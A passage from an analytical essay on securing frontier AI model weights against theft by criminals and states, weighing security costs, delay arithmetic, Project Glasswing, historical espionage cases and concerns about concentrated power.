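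Brundage compares weights to the private keys of root certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. A thief could use those keys to steal billions, yet their owners routinely keep them safe. But weights are harder to protect, because a root key usually stays offline in a small device that performs a few operations, while a commercial model's weights are in use day and night on thousands of chips. His plan also depends on limiting how fast data can leave. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits, with some considering them very useful and easy to live with, and others considering them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use.

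Brundage's test is hardest to pass when a model is new, because recreating the model becomes less expensive as methods improve. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and reports projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. A $2 billion model would fail the test even if stealing it took an OC5 attacker's whole budget of $1 billion. But if better methods keep halving the computing needed every eight months, recreating the same model after two years would cost about $250 million.

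The SL5 Task Force's target date is 2028 or 2029, so it claims less about what security can do now than either side of this argument might suggest. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to its draft, though Thiergart and colleagues note that this does not imply endorsement. The draft also describes hardware limits. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation still depends on protections in the server's main processor, and chip makers need years to change this.

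Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that nobody yet knows whether a firm at SL5 could still serve customers. She was confident only that firms could make an attack much more expensive.

How long the protection has to last makes a large difference. If a firm has a probability P of keeping its weights for two years, and the risk is the same every month, its chance of keeping them for t months is

P^(t ÷ 24)

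If the risk of theft is constant, a firm that meets the forum participant's standard of 80 to 90 per cent over two years has a 95 to 97 per cent chance of avoiding theft for six months. A firm with only an even chance over two years still has an 84 per cent chance over six months. Assuming constant risk is generous, since a state that already has a spy on the staff could copy a new model in its first week. Even so, a firm that cannot prevent theft forever may be able to delay it long enough to matter.

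The sceptic is probably right about a model that serves the public today and is a top-priority target for a leading state. Brundage's case is stronger for a few models that a firm can isolate, though nobody has tested it. Premise 4 is therefore plausible for criminals, uncertain for ordinary state operations, and for now probably false for the most determined state.

### What strict security costs

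The main drawback of tight security is slower research. Staff wait for approval to run an experiment or install a tool. They may be unable to export detailed results, because these could reveal something about the weights. They may also lose the help of the newest models, which by late 2026 do a good deal of AI firms' own research.

Some safety researchers expect restricted access to hurt their own field most, because much of their work requires wide access to the most capable model available so that they can probe how it behaves. Compartmentalizing work also reduces the number of people who can notice a mistake. If only 20 people may study a model, a fault that one researcher in 100 would have spotted will probably go unseen.

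A firm that tightens security alone also loses ground to its competitors. If security slows its progress by a share s, the firm loses 12 × s months a year against a rival working at full speed. At that rate, a three-month lead would last 1/(4 × s) years.

| Slowdown from security | Months lost per year | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.2 | 2.5 years |
| 25 per cent | 3 | 1 year |
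| 50 per cent | 6 | 6 months |

Brundage calls a slowdown of 50 per cent untenable for a company. Most security measures each slow a company down far less than that, which is why firms add them gradually, but he concedes that this is too slow to stop sophisticated states.

A firm that makes sacrifices for security may also gain little, because a state that wants a capability can steal it from whichever firm guards it worst. If one firm's model cannot be stolen but a careless rival builds an equal model three months later, the careful firm has delayed the thief by about three months.

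Shared projects would make security cheaper, but they would not make a careless firm adopt it. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for research on confidential computing and for thorough tests of it. He also proposes free, well-documented designs for interfaces that let staff query and further train a model without copying it, so that each firm does not have to invent its own. IFP has published a proposal for a national sprint towards SL5.

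Common security rules could bind every American developer equally. A separate RAND study examined how regulators enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries and outlined three approaches for AI, including government-enforced standards for developers of high-risk models. A 10 per cent slowdown for every American developer would still set them back a little over a month a year relative to foreign developers. That delay seems acceptable if the rules prevent even one theft that would have advanced a rival by several months.

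### The earliest route

Premise 5 depends on dates. An actor obtains a capability on the earliest date at which any route delivers it:

T = min(theft, distillation, own training, open release)

Better security for the weights changes only the date of theft. Let U be the month in which the actor could steal the weights under present security, P the month under better security, and R the earliest month in which some other route would deliver an equal model. The delay that the better security buys is

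min(P, R) − min(U, R)

Suppose a thief could steal a model's weights in month 1, and someone will release an equally good open model in month 6. Protection that holds until month 4 delays the thief by three months. Protection that holds for two years delays the thief by five months, as perfect protection would, because the thief can download the open model in month 6. If the open model is released before the thief could have stolen the weights, protecting them causes no delay.

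Since nobody knows whether a theft will succeed, it makes more sense to work with probabilities. If better security lowers the chance of an early theft from 60 to 20 per cent, the expected delay in this example is

(0.6 − 0.2) × 5 = 2 months

though the actual result will be either the full five months or nothing.

These calculations show why estimates of the damage from a theft differ so much. Gekker and colleagues warn that theft could erase potentially years of technological advantage. The measured gap between leading American and Chinese models is only about half a year, so this could be true only if the thief would otherwise fall much further behind, or if no other developer would match the stolen model for a long time.

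#### Different actors and different models

The figures below are illustrative. The months run from the day the developer finishes the model.

| Actor | Model | Theft possible | Earliest other route | Delay from perfect protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | On sale | Month 1 | Month 6: its own firms catch up, helped by distillation | 5 months |
| Leading state | Internal only | Month 1 | Month 13: its own firms catch up with little distillation | 12 months |
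| Criminal group | On sale, ordinary security | Month 3 | Month 6: open release | 3 months |
| Criminal group | On sale, SL3 security | Month 24, if ever | Month 6: open release | None beyond what SL3 already provides |
| Anyone | GPT-4-class | Month 1 | Already open | None |

The 13-month figure comes from an estimate, cited by 80,000 Hours, of how far Chinese companies would lag based on computing power alone. The actual lag for an internal model could be shorter, because rivals could still distil the developer's older models.

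A criminal group cannot train a frontier model, so it can normally get one only by stealing the weights or using weights that others have released openly. A state with few chips is in a similar position, and might gain more from a theft than a leading state would.

Protection delays proliferation longest for a model that the developer uses only internally. Nobody outside can distil it, and rivals may not know what it can do. It is also the easiest to isolate, because customers don't need access to it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* focuses on these models, and the SL5 draft is aimed at a similar case. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for the kind of model that most warrants strict security.

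Guarding the weights does not stop a rival from using stolen methods to train its own model sooner. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, grants that stealing GPT-4's weights would matter little compared with stealing much more capable models later. But it warns that firms were already developing the methods behind those later models.

The formula also leaves out how the routes affect each other. If a state steals a model and passes it to a company that publishes something based on it, criminals get an openly available model of equal ability sooner. In that case, keeping the state out also delays the criminals. But a state that fails to steal the weights may put more effort into distillation. "Equal" has to mean equal in the ability that matters, such as hacking, rather than on average across many tests.

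### When a few months matter

A delay is useful if people use it to prepare. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, recommends relying on "adaptation buffers" instead of trying to stop a capability from spreading. *Helen Toner*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, describes such a buffer as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and when it becomes widely accessible. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, likewise argue that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that controls hinder good uses. They want society to reduce the harm a given capability does once it has spread.

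Weight security and adaptation are more compatible than Toner's title suggests. If the buffer for adapting was due to last until month 6, a theft in month 1 that led to a public leak would end it early. Security can prevent this, but it can't extend the buffer past the point when the capability would spread by other routes.

#### Time to fix software

Project Glasswing is the best evidence so far of what defenders do with a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own code and open-source software for flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared firms that had access with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded.

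Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, although there were many more to fix.

The effect on attacks is less clear. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and after it that share fell by about two thirds. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so much of the fall may reflect the larger number of flaws disclosed. Mosk thinks the pattern is consistent with defenders having found flaws before attackers did. That would prevent future attacks, which a study covering a few months can hardly detect.

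Mosk's working paper has other limits. Anthropic chose the firms, and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. Mosk could see when a vendor published a fix but not when customers installed it. Still, the head start clearly led to many repairs, and it existed because Anthropic restricted access and kept the weights. If criminals had obtained the weights in April, they could have searched the same code at the same time.

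Open models trail closed ones on hacking by four to seven months. That is enough time for a software company to fix thousands of flaws, but much too little to replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations, or to develop and stockpile a new vaccine. A delay of half a year helps with defences that take years only if work on them began well before it.

#### AI that speeds up its own development

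A delay of months could matter much more if a model does most of the research on its successor. Suppose a developer has a model that can do nine tenths of its AI research. The developer expects to need four months to build a much better model, and four more to build one far beyond human ability. A rival with a fifth of the computing power steals the first model. At a fifth of the speed, the rival would need 40 months for both steps, so the developer seems to have plenty of time.

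But neither side knows these figures precisely. The developer may fear that the rival needs only five months, and hurry to finish first. If the rival could not steal the model and first needed at least 12 months to build its own, the developer could count on 17 months instead of five. It could then spend more than half its computing power on safety and still expect to finish ahead, and it would have time to negotiate.

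Other people in this debate think that theft might calm a race, but their two arguments are not very convincing. The first is that a government that can inspect its rival's best model does not have to assume the worst about it, much as counting another country's warheads can make an arms race less frantic. But stealing a research model also speeds up the thief's own work, while counting warheads does not add to anyone's arsenal. The second is that a company has less reason to rush if it expects rivals to copy its work at once. But companies have strong commercial reasons to move fast whether or not a spy is copying their models.

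Keeping the weights secure gives the leading developer time to be cautious, but the argument for security depends on how the developer uses that time. A developer with a safe lead of 17 months might use it for testing, or might use all its chips to extend the lead.

### Two historical comparisons

#### Soviet atomic espionage

In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years, so without it the first test would have come in 1950 or 1951.

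The case fits the theft of AI methods well. Soviet physicists were able and already knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, and the American government had published a general account of the Manhattan Project in August 1945. Secrecy could therefore have delayed them but not stopped them. The project's guards, remote site and strict limits on what each worker knew also failed to stop a few well-placed insiders from passing on secrets, which supports the sceptic's view of premise 4.

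The Fuchs case fits the theft of weights less well, because Fuchs supplied a design, not a bomb. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, which took most of the four years. Someone who steals weights has the finished product and needs only chips to use it. The aftermath was different too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that governments could enforce limits on nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Chips are only a partial equivalent for AI.

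#### The NSA's hacking tools

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. On 12 May a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

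This theft resembles a leak of model weights in several ways. Anyone could copy the stolen files, which made them impossible to recall. Their publication gave a weaker actor an ability that one of the most capable intelligence services had developed. The organisation they were stolen from also had far more experience of secrecy than any AI company has.

But the tools were tiny compared with a frontier model, so limits on outgoing data would not have helped. EternalBlue also became less useful as people updated their computers, whereas a model that finds new flaws would stay dangerous for longer.

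Microsoft had released a fix on 14 March, 59 days before WannaCry, but many victims had not installed it. The same could happen after an AI model finds thousands of flaws, and Mosk's data would not show it because they cover vendors' fixes, not whether users install them. A five-month delay may protect a large software company but do nothing for a hospital that has not updated its computers in a year.

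### Does secrecy concentrate power?

Securing weights also limits the most capable models to a few companies and perhaps one government. Some critics fear this more than theft. A small group with sole control of very capable AI could use it to dominate everyone else, and secrecy would make this harder to notice. These critics see the spread of AI as a safeguard, because several groups with similar models can check each other. Toner calls adaptation a "less authoritarian" strategy than nonproliferation.

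Project Glasswing is a mild example, in which a private company, Anthropic, decided who could defend themselves first. The firms it chose could repair their software with the best tool available, while Chinese and Russian firms could not, and independent security researchers had to use weaker models. Researchers who had worked only on the chosen firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it after the launch and moved much of their effort to other companies' products.

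One reply is that theft rarely spreads power to the public. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model will probably keep it secret, leaving two unaccountable groups with the model instead of one. The public gains power only if somebody publishes the weights, which also makes them available to criminals. People who think a model should be widely available therefore have a good reason to argue for its release, but not for weak security.

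Another reply is that a firm can guard a model's weights without hiding how the model behaves. Outside evaluators can question the model and test it for dangerous abilities through an interface that never lets them copy the weights, and they can publish what they find. They could do interpretability work in an isolated room, as the firm's own researchers would.

This works well for models on sale, which outsiders can already test. It works less well between rival governments, because a government given access to a model cannot easily tell whether it is the developer's best one. It fails for internal models that nobody outside has heard of, and those are the models for which strict security buys the most time. A developer that keeps such a model under strict security should tell independent evaluators that it exists and let them test it, which is possible without letting them copy the weights.
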